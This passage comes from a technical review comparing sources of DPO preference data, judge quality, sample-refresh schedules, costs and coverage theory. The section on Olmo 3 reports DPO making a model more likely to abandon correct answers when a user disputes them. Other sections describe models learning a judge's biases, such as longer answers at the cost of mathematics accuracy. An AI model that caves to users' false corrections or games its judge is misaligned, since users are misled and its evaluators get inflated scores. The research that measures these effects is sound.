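$$\text{accuracy} = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c-p_r)$$

If 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected responses have bullet points, only the chosen response has them in 63% of pairs, and 34% of pairs are ties. A rule that picks the response with bullet points and guesses at random on ties has an accuracy of $0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80$, even though it ignores the content. If the rejected responses use the feature more often, the opposite rule works equally well.

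A larger dataset doesn't help, because the same two models write every new pair. The average difference can also be small when the differences on particular kinds of prompts are large. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.3 on mathematics prompts but 0.3 and 0.9 on an equal number of coding prompts, the average difference is zero, but a model that can distinguish mathematics from code can still predict correctly 80% of the time.

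The formula for DPO's ideal solution shows why such a cue matters. Suppose the responses differ only in whether they have bullet points. Responses with bullet points are three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, while responses without them are seven times as common among the rejected. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of using bullet points grow by a factor of $21^{10}$, so the trained model would use them almost every time.

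When many models write the responses, the response from the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so differences in style partly cancel. They don't cancel completely if better models also tend to share a habit, such as writing longer responses.

Curci and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B-SFT, using a dataset that Olmo's developers had built for that model from many models' judged responses. Training on this dataset raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. They then had pairs of models rewrite the responses to the same prompts, always treating the larger model's response as the chosen one. Across five such pairs, the benchmark average fell by a mean of 0.14 points, and the best pair raised it by only 0.67.

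Differences in length can't explain all of these results. The chosen response was longer in more than 80% of the Qwen and Gemma response pairs, but in fewer than half of the OLMo response pairs, which also worked badly. A classifier that used only 11 formatting features of mathematics answers could still separate chosen from rejected responses well for one pair of OLMo models, and perfectly for another pair of models.

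The original dataset also had a judge, so the number of writers wasn't the only difference. Curci and colleagues used nine writers without a judge, and their gains came mostly from better instruction-following. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on an instruction-following benchmark and lost 3.1 points on GSM8K.

### A side effect in Olmo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of this bias. The researchers asked models factual questions, told them their correct answers were wrong, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

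The Qwen pairs caused most of the increase. Training on them alone raised the rate to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. The judged pairs from many models raised the rate less than half as much as the full dataset did.

Hardly any of the training pairs showed a user correcting the model, and the researchers found none in which the model wrongly gave in. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO evidently transferred this difference to the trained model through responses about other subjects. Across 15 pairs of models from three families, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses had a much smaller effect, as one would expect if the contrast between the two models that generated the responses causes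 the problem.

### Where the findings conflict

These results all fit the idea that DPO amplifies whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, such as quality or style. The studies also agree that a pair needs some contrast, however good its responses are.

The two studies disagree about how good the chosen response should be. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from chosen responses above the trained model's own level, whereas *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reported win rates that kept rising as the chosen responses improved. Both studies started from the Tülu 3 SFT model, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement. The choice of benchmarks may partly explain it, because the gains in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were largest on AlpacaEval, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues averaged.

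The amount of data could also matter. Geng and colleagues' best weak pairs brought the model to 36.1 on AlpacaEval, almost level with the 36.5 from the best chosen responses in the other study, but they had 271,000 prompts, more than six times as many as that study.

The results conflict more sharply for single pairs of writers. Geng and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model's average from 50.0 to 55.0 using responses from one pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. That is slightly above the 54.8 it reached with its official many-model dataset. For the 1-billion-parameter version, Curci and colleagues found almost no benefit from any single pair. The judge probably doesn't explain the difference, since relabelling the Qwen2.5 response pairs with GPT-4o changed the Tülu model's average by only half a point. A larger model may be less easily misled by style, or the two Qwen2.5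 models may write more alike than the pairs Curci and colleagues tried. Training both sizes of OLMo 2 on the same Qwen2.5 response pairs would help separate these explanations.

### Safety training

*More is Less* compared sources of preference pairs to find which makes models safest. It trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how often each gave a seriously harmful answer to 100 test requests. The rate was lowest for all six models when each trained on pairs it had written itself, ranked by a reward model.

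For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 16% after training on pairs of its own responses and 56% when GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and Llama every rejected one. Training on pools of responses from many models, ranked by the reward model, gave rates of 26% to 30%. Scores on general benchmarks barely differed between these data sources.

A simple classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly when GPT-4o wrote one side. This looks like the bias that Curci and colleagues describe, but removing differences in length, formatting or relevance from a similar dataset didn't make the model noticeably safer. The researchers couldn't identify what shortcut, if any, the model was learning.

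Fresh samples avoid this kind of shortcut because the same model writes both responses, so style can predict the label only if the judge prefers a certain style. Static pairs also avoid it if one outside model writes both responses, as with the Llama-3 responses in the test of the two-stage explanation. But avoiding the shortcut isn't enough to make pairs useful. The original Zephyr's own samples avoided it, but Sun and colleagues found that they helped the model less than half as much as UltraFeedback did.

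## Experiments on the judge and on how often samples are refreshed

A model's own samples have no preference labels, so their usefulness depends on the judge that ranks them. Ranking them is harder than ranking most pairs in a fixed dataset, because the two responses are often close in quality and training keeps changing how the model writes.

### Close pairs and noisy labels

Two samples from one model reflect the same abilities and tendencies, so one is seldom much better than the other. By contrast, UltraFeedback can pair an answer from GPT-4 with a much weaker one from Alpaca-7B.

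To see how much this matters, suppose the quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of $\tau$. The judge's score for each response is its quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of $\epsilon$. If both are normally distributed, the probability that the judge picks the better response, and the average true lead $G$ of the chosen response over the rejected one, are

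$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\tau}{\epsilon}, \qquad G = \frac{2\tau^2}{\sqrt{\pi(\tau^2+\epsilon^2)}}$$

| Spread in quality, relative to the judge's error | Correct labels | True lead of the chosen response, relative to the judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 3.21 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.07 |

From the first row to the last, the spread in quality falls by a factor of 12, but the true lead falls by a factor of 47. DPO treats every label as certain, so a near-tie initially pushes the model as hard as a clear win, but in a nearly random direction.

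A judge can also lose accuracy during training. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and is most reliable on responses like those in the set, but each round moves the responses of the model being trained further from them. Training also steers that model towards responses the judge overrates, which is why win rates eventually fell in Tang and colleagues' online runs.

### A weak judge offline and online

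*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (March 2026) tested a weak judge in both settings. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new output layer that produces a single score, trained it on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, and used it to label the remaining pairs. It agreed with the human labels 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 61% on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries.

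The CW-DPO method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the judge's confidence. If the judge's scores for the two responses differ by $\Delta$, the weight is $2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$. A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, while a difference of 3 gives 0.91.

Offline, this worked well even though the judge was inaccurate. The win rate is how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the SFT model's, so 50% means no improvement. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on HH-RLHF was 75.2% after training with the weak judge's weighted labels, compared with 72.7% after training on the whole dataset with human labels.

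They then trained Qwen2.5-3B online, with either the weak judge or a dedicated reward model labelling its fresh samples.

| Source of responses | Judge | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | Dedicated reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Fresh samples | Weak judge, unweighted | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Fresh samples | Weak judge, weighted by confidence | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Static pairs | Weak judge, weighted by confidence | 61.3 | 56.6 |

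With the weak judge, online training barely improved the model on HH-RLHF and made it worse than the SFT model on TL;DR. Weighting by the judge's confidence made little difference, although it should have limited the damage from close pairs, apparently because that confidence was no more reliable than the judge's choices.

The offline scores for the same two models are higher in the paper's main results, at 73.3 and 62.7. Using those scores would widen the gap between static pairs and fresh samples under the weak judge.

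The researchers attribute this to distribution shift. When they plotted the responses by content, the fresh samples lay in a different region from the static responses the judge had trained on. But the dedicated reward model also stayed fixed while the model being trained changed, and it too has only 0.5 billion parameters. The reward model's training data may have covered more kinds of response. Measuring both judges' accuracy on the fresh samples would test this.

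The table also has no run on static pairs labelled by the dedicated reward model, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 85.3 came from fresh samples and how much from the better judge. The boundary score relies on the same kind of judgment, so it could also lead to training a model on its own samples when the judge can't rank them.

### Longer answers and worse mathematics

The simple model of a noisy judge also describes how a trained model can learn the judge's errors. When a judge chooses between responses by score, on average a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\epsilon^2)$ of the winner's lead reflects real quality, where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the standard deviations of quality and of the judge's error. This fraction is 90% when $\tau = 3\epsilon$ but only 6% when $\tau = \epsilon/4$. Random errors largely cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long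 answers, does not.

Researchers at Meta saw this bias in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with the reward model Athene-RM-8B as the judge. Responses generally grew longer during training when the model kept generating new samples. To limit the effect, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest reward after adjusting for length.

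The online model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o judging, rose from 32.0 to 62.8, but its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The judge had rewarded answers that looked good, and a mathematical mistake would have lowered the reward on few of the prompts. With automatically checked mathematics problems added to the training, the model scored 57.3% on MATH500 and still reached 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

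*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes three rounds of online DPO with separate corrections for wrong labels, excessive optimisation against the judge, and long answers. The version with all three corrections had a higher length-controlled win rate than plain online DPO or the versions with only one correction.

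### Models that judge themselves

In a self-rewarding loop, the model being trained is also the judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop on a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each prompt, scored them, and then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Answer length (characters) |
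|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.73 | 5.96 | 1,324 |
| 1 | 13.29 | 10.99 | 1,567 |
| 2 | 17.00 | 15.71 | 1,789 |
| 3 | 17.54 | 17.08 | 1,865 |
| 4 | 19.92 | 19.69 | 1,882 |

Answers grew 42% longer over four rounds. The length-controlled win rate also rose, so the extra text wasn't all padding, but it gained 8.3 points in the first two rounds and only 2.9 in the last two. The Arena-Hard score fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the final round, a change within the margin of error.

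The researchers attribute the slowdown to a loss of contrast within pairs. Using GPT-4o-mini as a neutral scorer, they found that the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold during training. As the model improved, its worst samples improved too, which left DPO with less contrast to learn from.

Their remedy draws rejected responses from the initial model whenever its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. This alone raised the final length-controlled win rate from 19.92 to 25.73. They also trained a temporary model one step ahead and used it to generate better chosen responses. This brought the win rate to 27.94 in two rounds instead of four, with about the same compute.

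Some of this gain could come from longer answers. The initial model wrote the shortest answers, so using them as the rejected responses teaches the model being trained to write longer ones. Its final answers averaged 2,063 characters, longer than in any round of the ordinary loop.

Replacing the model's own scores with those of AutoJ-13B, a separate model trained to evaluate responses, also improved both the ordinary loop and the modified one. The 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ gave about the same results as self-judging.

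*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for loops of this kind. Its judge is simply the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. Putting that reward into the formula from which DPO starts shows what one ideal round would do:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y|x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 4 times as probable after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. This helps if the model's most probable answer is usually its best. But the process adds no outside information, and the samples become more alike with every round.

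A model's outputs can become less varied even when the judge is accurate. In Meta's mathematics runs, where a program checked the answers, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities fell sharply whenever training refreshed the samples. A loss term that rewarded a wider spread did not reliably prevent this.

### Refreshing every update, or every hundred

The same Meta experiments are the most direct test of how fresh a model's samples need to be for DPO. The researchers varied the number of updates between refreshes, when the copy of the model that writes responses receives the latest weights. Offline DPO here never refreshes, so all its pairs come from the starting model. Semi-online DPO refreshes, but less often than online DPO. All the pairs are the model's own samples rather than answers from other models.

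For mathematics, the chosen response was a random correct solution and the rejected one a random incorrect one. The researchers skipped prompts whose samples were all correct or all incorrect. They also ran Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that favors responses scoring above their group's average. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
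|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. On MATH500, it gained 11.5 points over the starting model, nearly twice the 6.3 points from offline training. AMC23 is too small to distinguish the methods, with standard errors of about 5 points.

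For each open-ended prompt, Athene-RM-8B scored several samples, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the preference pair. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard scores, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.2 |
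| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline training nearly doubled the AlpacaEval win rate, and refreshing the samples added another 25 to 30 points. The paper describes semi-online and online DPO as similar, which holds for AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 updates scored about 7 points below refreshing every 5 or every 1, a difference larger than the reported uncertainty.

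An interval of 100 updates was too unstable to use for open-ended prompts, but that doesn't prove that such tasks need fresher samples. The mathematics runs used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and updated the reference model at each refresh, while the open-ended runs used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and kept the reference model fixed. Both choices let the open-ended model move further from its old samples.

Repetition may also be part of why the offline run did worse. The open-ended runs lasted up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, or 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. If the offline run kept one pair per prompt, it trained on the same 1,000 pairs in every pass, while the online run got new responses each time.

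These results strengthen the concern that Sun and colleagues underestimated how much Zephyr could gain from its own samples, because they refreshed those samples about every 500 updates.

### How other algorithms cope with stale samples

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) also varied the age of samples, using small models that summarised Reddit posts. They generated between 1 and 64 batches at a time, then made one update on each batch. With 64 batches at a time, they generated new samples only four times in a full run of 256 updates.

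Performance generally declined as samples aged, but sampling one or two batches at a time gave similar results. Online DPO tolerated old samples better than PPO and RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and was the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64 batches at a time. Its tolerance grew with the size of the model being trained, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Using a larger reward model did not increase it.

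Staleness hurt a loss that only imitated the better of two samples more than it hurt online DPO, so the researchers suggested that the contrast within each pair makes DPO robust to staleness. In Tang and colleagues' earlier shuffling test, the imitation loss was the less affected of the two. However, shuffling is a harsher change, because it can give an early model samples from a much later one.

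GRPO can fail abruptly when samples are refreshed too rarely. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (September 2026) reported on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learning school mathematics. When samples were refreshed every 96 updates, none of the three runs collapsed, and they ended at about 86% accuracy. When samples were refreshed every 192 updates, all three runs climbed to about 81%, then collapsed between updates 185 and 190 and ended at 47% to 61%.

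GRPO is a different algorithm, so these intervals don't carry over to DPO. Pan's version corrects for stale samples with importance weights, which the DPO loss doesn't have. Each token's effect is multiplied by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled, up to a cap of 2. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that old samples make some importance weights extremely large, so a few responses dominate the update.

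Two of Pan's findings could still be worth testing with DPO. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 made the 192-update interval safe, with the same final accuracy as the 96-update interval at temperature 1. A 7-billion-parameter model failed sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, whereas Noukhovitch and colleagues found larger models more tolerant.

### Llama 3's six rounds

Large developers have long refreshed their data in rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training at Meta. After each round, Meta deployed several of its newest models, and annotators compared responses from two of them to each prompt. The models had different training data or recipes, which added variety, and some were better at particular skills such as coding. Annotators sometimes edited the chosen response to make a third, better one.

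DPO used only the latest batches of comparisons, while the reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far. This kept the DPO pairs close to the current model's outputs and included its recent responses in the reward model's training data. Meta also made the prompts more difficult as the models improved. The recipe falls between the categories used in the experiments because the responses were not a fixed set from unrelated models, but they did not come strictly from the model being trained either.

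### What fresh samples cost

Refreshing samples more often doesn't necessarily require more of them. If every update uses new responses, a training run needs the same number of responses whether the model generates them one batch or a hundred batches at a time. Generating more batches at a time is faster mainly because fewer processors sit idle.

A rough budget shows the scale. The number of updates, the batch size and the division of processors come from Meta's open-ended runs, and the rest are assumptions:

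- Training lasts 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each. The model writes 8 responses of 500 tokens to each prompt, and DPO uses 2 of them.
- The model and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. Writing or reading a token takes 2 operations per parameter. Training on one takes 8, including a pass through the reference model.
- A GPU costs $3 an hour. It performs 400 trillion operations a second when training or judging, but only 40 trillion when generating text, which uses the hardware less efficiently.
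- Prompt tokens cost nothing.

| Step | Tokens processed | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 192 million | 21.3 | $64 |
| Labelling | 192 million | 2.1 | $6.40 |
| Training | 48 million | 2.1 | $6.40 |
| Total | | 25.6 | $77 |

Training on the same number of static pairs would cost $6.40, for the last step alone, or about a twelfth as much. Sampling once from the starting model for 1,000 prompts and reusing those pairs throughout would cost about $8 in total.

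These figures assume that no GPU sits idle. Meta assigned 32 GPUs to training and 8 to generating responses. If the 32 training GPUs sat idle while the other 8 did all the sampling and labelling, the run would take three hours and cost $360. If the samples were refreshed every 100 updates, all 40 GPUs could sample together and then train together, which would bring the cost back towards $77.

Running generation and training at the same time is another way to reduce waiting. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained on samples that were one update old while the model generated the next batch. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was about 40% faster than alternating between generation and training, and final performance was equal.

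A more expensive judge would change the budget more than any refresh schedule. If a language model costs $2 per million tokens and reads 1,000 tokens, including instructions, to score each response, labelling would cost $768. Paying people 50 cents per comparison to label the 48,000 pairs would cost $24,000.

### Agents that search the web

Sampling becomes far more expensive when the model must use outside tools. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web over many steps. In a trial of online GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, the 1,500 updates in the budget above would cost about $10,500 and take at least 500 hours.

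They therefore sampled only once. The SFT model made several attempts at each task, a strong language model scored the attempts, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst. This produced about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

| Benchmark | SFT model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 11.7 | 13.8 |
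| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

DPO improved all six scores, by 2.2 points on average, so a single batch of the model's own samples can be worth collecting. Most of the agent's ability came from supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 examples of successful research.

The researchers list zero extra searches for their offline training, but sampling the data required searches. With at most four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs required at least 5,250 tasks and 21,000 attempts. The advantage is that they made these attempts only once, and other developers can now reuse the data.

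The OffSeeker results don't rule out a gain from online training. Among the other agents listed in the paper, online reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter model, from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, but DeepDive-9B, closer to OffSeeker in size, went from 15.7 to 15.1. Giving OffSeeker a second batch of samples after its first DPO round would show whether refreshing them is worthwhile.

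## Mathematical arguments about coverage and unlikely responses

A second batch of samples helps most when it contains good responses that the first batch missed. Theorists study this through coverage, which measures how well the data includes the responses a good model would give. Their proofs explain why a model's fresh samples can work better than its old ones, but explain much less about data written by other models.

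### Coverage with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference model | Ideal model | Ideal divided by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| C | 1% | 70% | 70 |

The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios. For a model $\pi$ and data drawn from a distribution $\mu$,

$$C = \max_{y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

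The coefficient here is 70, and lower values mean better coverage. A hundred pairs sampled from the reference model would contain about two copies of C, the response that matters most. If training on those pairs raises C's probability to 10%, the coefficient can fall to 7, and the next hundred pairs will contain about 20 copies. A static dataset in which other models wrote A, B and C equally often would have a coefficient of 2.1 from the start.

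### Why offline DPO needs more coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares offline DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods start from the same fixed preference data, but RLHF fits a reward model to that data and then trains the language model on its own samples.

Their results depend on two versions of the coefficient. Global coverage takes the largest ratio over every possible model, including one that always answers C, so it is 100 in the example. Local coverage takes it only over models within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. If the KL limit is 1, a model can give C at most 36% of the time, so the local coefficient is about 36.

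Song and colleagues proved that offline DPO can fail completely without global coverage. In their counterexample, the possible responses are A, B and C, but the reference model never produces C, so the training pairs contain only A and B. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and DPO's implied rewards for A and B are both too low by just 0.01. Both responses are then about 10% less likely than they should be, and the missing probability goes to C. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between the implied rewards for A and B. But the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so the model gets the worst possible score on the objective from which DPO was derived.

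Reinforcement learning avoids this because a model that starts giving C also samples it during training and pays the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained model's KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. For both methods, Song and colleagues bound the gap between the trained model and the ideal one by a constant times

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. For offline DPO, $C$ is the global coefficient. For reinforcement learning it is the local one, which is never larger.

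It is less clear how much this matters for real language models. They never assign a response a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite divergence is a limiting case. The local coefficient can still be so large that the bound is useless. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. A model could stay within that limit while giving one response 17% of the time, even if the reference model assigned that response a log-probability of −120. The coefficient would then be about $10^{51}$. Song and colleagues recognise this problem and assume that the local coefficient is reasonably small.

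Their theorem also doesn't cover online DPO, which they left to future work. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) applies a similar analysis to this case and finds that the coverage gap between online DPO and reinforcement learning vanishes as the model draws more samples. But online DPO still inherits the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses.

### Limiting drift with unlabelled samples

Song and colleagues designed HyPO to fix the weakness shown by their counterexample. Each update adds a penalty on the KL divergence to the DPO loss on static pairs. The divergence is estimated from the model's fresh samples, which no judge has to label. Li and Khashabi later compared HyPO with SimpleMix.

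They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 judging the results.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO also did better than DPO when used to train the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. It raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 26.0 to 30.7, while DPO raised it to 28.4.

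These results help explain why sampling is useful even when it adds no human judgments, a puzzle Tang and colleagues raised. HyPO's samples are unlabelled, so their benefit must come from limiting the model's drift. A larger $\beta$ might have limited drift too, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether sampling does this better. HyPO still scored below PPO on the summaries, so limiting drift is probably only part of the benefit of online training. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better to new responses.

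### When an unseen response should become more likely

It isn't always bad for probability to move to responses outside the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses described by two features: $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the training pairs contain only the first two. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the first response the best and contradict its conclusion.)

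From those pairs, a model can learn that moving from the first feature towards the second raises the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal probabilities of the three responses are 0.01%, 1.1% and 98.9%. Both responses in the training pairs become much less likely, while the best response, which never appeared in them, becomes almost certain. So a fall in the probability of chosen responses, which many researchers have seen in DPO, doesn't necessarily mean training has gone wrong.

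This works only if the responses share features. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, DPO correctly made the best unseen response more likely. In another simulation, with 500 unrelated responses, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses even though the pairs contained no information about their quality.

### How each batch improves the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, but it changes as a model trains. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse that change for online DPO. They assume a linear softmax model, which adjusts a base model $\pi_0$ using a fixed list of $d$ features:

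$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

The vector $\phi(x,y)$ contains the response's features, and training changes only their weights, $\theta$. The error $r$ is the distance between the current weights and the ideal ones, and $R$ limits the size of the ideal weights.

Coverage here depends on how much the features vary among the responses in the data. If every response has the same length, you can't tell from the data whether length matters. $C(r)$ is the worst coefficient among models within distance $r$ of the ideal, and is at most $e^{2r}$.

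In each round, the current model writes $n$ pairs, a perfect Bradley-Terry judge labels them, and DPO fits the model to the new pairs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error after round $k+1$ satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A smaller error improves the coverage of the next batch, which reduces the error again. For example, suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the starting error is 3 and each batch has 400 pairs. The offline learner gets the same number of pairs, but they all come from the base model.

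| Batches | On-policy error | Offline error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

The first batch is equally useful to both learners. After that, the on-policy error falls quickly until the batch size limits it. The offline learner would need about 123,000 pairs to match the on-policy learner's error after 1,200.

The batches have to be large enough for this to start. With 40 pairs per batch, the formula gives an error of 3.2 after the first round, which is no improvement. In the theorem, the threshold is proportional to $C(R)$, with further factors for the number of features and the desired speed. Above it, the squared error after $K$ rounds is at most about

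$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2\eta^{2K}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a number below 1. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. No method that learns from $n$ pairs sampled from the base model can guarantee an error below about $\sqrt{d\,C(R)/n}$ in the worst case. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the offline learner therefore needs at least about $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ pairs, while the on-policy learner needs about $C(R)\ln(R/\epsilon)$ or $R^2/\epsilon^2$, whichever is larger.

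If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance from the ideal, the best schedule has a large first batch to make up for poor coverage, smaller batches in the middle, and a large last batch for precision.

### Where real training differs

A neural network changes its features as it learns, and real judges make mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that with an imperfect judge, the model converges to the judge's preferences instead.

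They also keep the base model as the reference model throughout. If each round made the latest checkpoint the new reference, the rewards would compound. After $K$ ideal rounds, the result would be

$$\pi_K(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. Sun and colleagues did reset the reference model, so their second round aimed at a more extreme solution than their first, even though $\beta$ stayed at 0.01.

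The experiments by Kim and colleagues support the general prediction. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with ArmoRM as the judge, either on a new batch of samples in each of three rounds or three times on samples from the base model. The on-policy rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 31.97 to 39.83, 43.16 and then 45.44, while offline training reached 41.26. Offline training did slightly better on the science questions in ARC-Challenge (65.6 against 64.5) and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.2 against 55.5).

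### Static data from better models

The offline learner in this theorem trains only on the base model's own responses, unlike a model trained on UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues say that when the responses come from a different language model, the bound should use the coverage of that model's responses instead of the base model's. Such a dataset could cover the ideal responses much better than the base model does, as in the three-response example, where the coefficient fell from 70 to 2.1. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that Zephyr's own samples should have worked better than UltraFeedback.

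Another of their theorems supports combining the two sources, with half of each batch coming from the current model and half from a fixed distribution chosen in advance so that the features vary in every useful direction. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the base model's coverage. This resembles Li and Khashabi's even mixture, but UltraFeedback's responses weren't selected by such a calculation, and Kim and colleagues didn't test the method on language models.

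### Could poor coverage explain Zephyr?

The batch-size threshold may explain why weak models gain little from their own samples. If the original Zephyr had poor coverage of good responses, 61,000 pairs might have been too few for rapid improvement. A round of training on UltraFeedback could have improved its coverage enough for the next batch of its own samples to work well.

This is conjecture. The closest support in the paper is a remark that, in earlier proofs, a badly skewed base model is unlikely to sample the best response even once. Nobody has measured the threshold for a real language model. The threshold also comes from an upper bound on the error, so a model could still improve quickly below it.

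Zephyr's results fit the idea only partly. Measured in odds, its own samples helped about as much before the static round as after it, so that round doesn't seem to have moved Zephyr past a threshold. Llama-3's samples presumably covered good responses better than Zephyr's did, yet in the first round they helped Zephyr no more than its own samples. A direct test would be to train the original Zephyr on 15,000, 60,000 and 240,000 pairs of its own samples. If a threshold matters, the gain should rise sharply somewhere in that range.

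### Responses the reference model almost never gives

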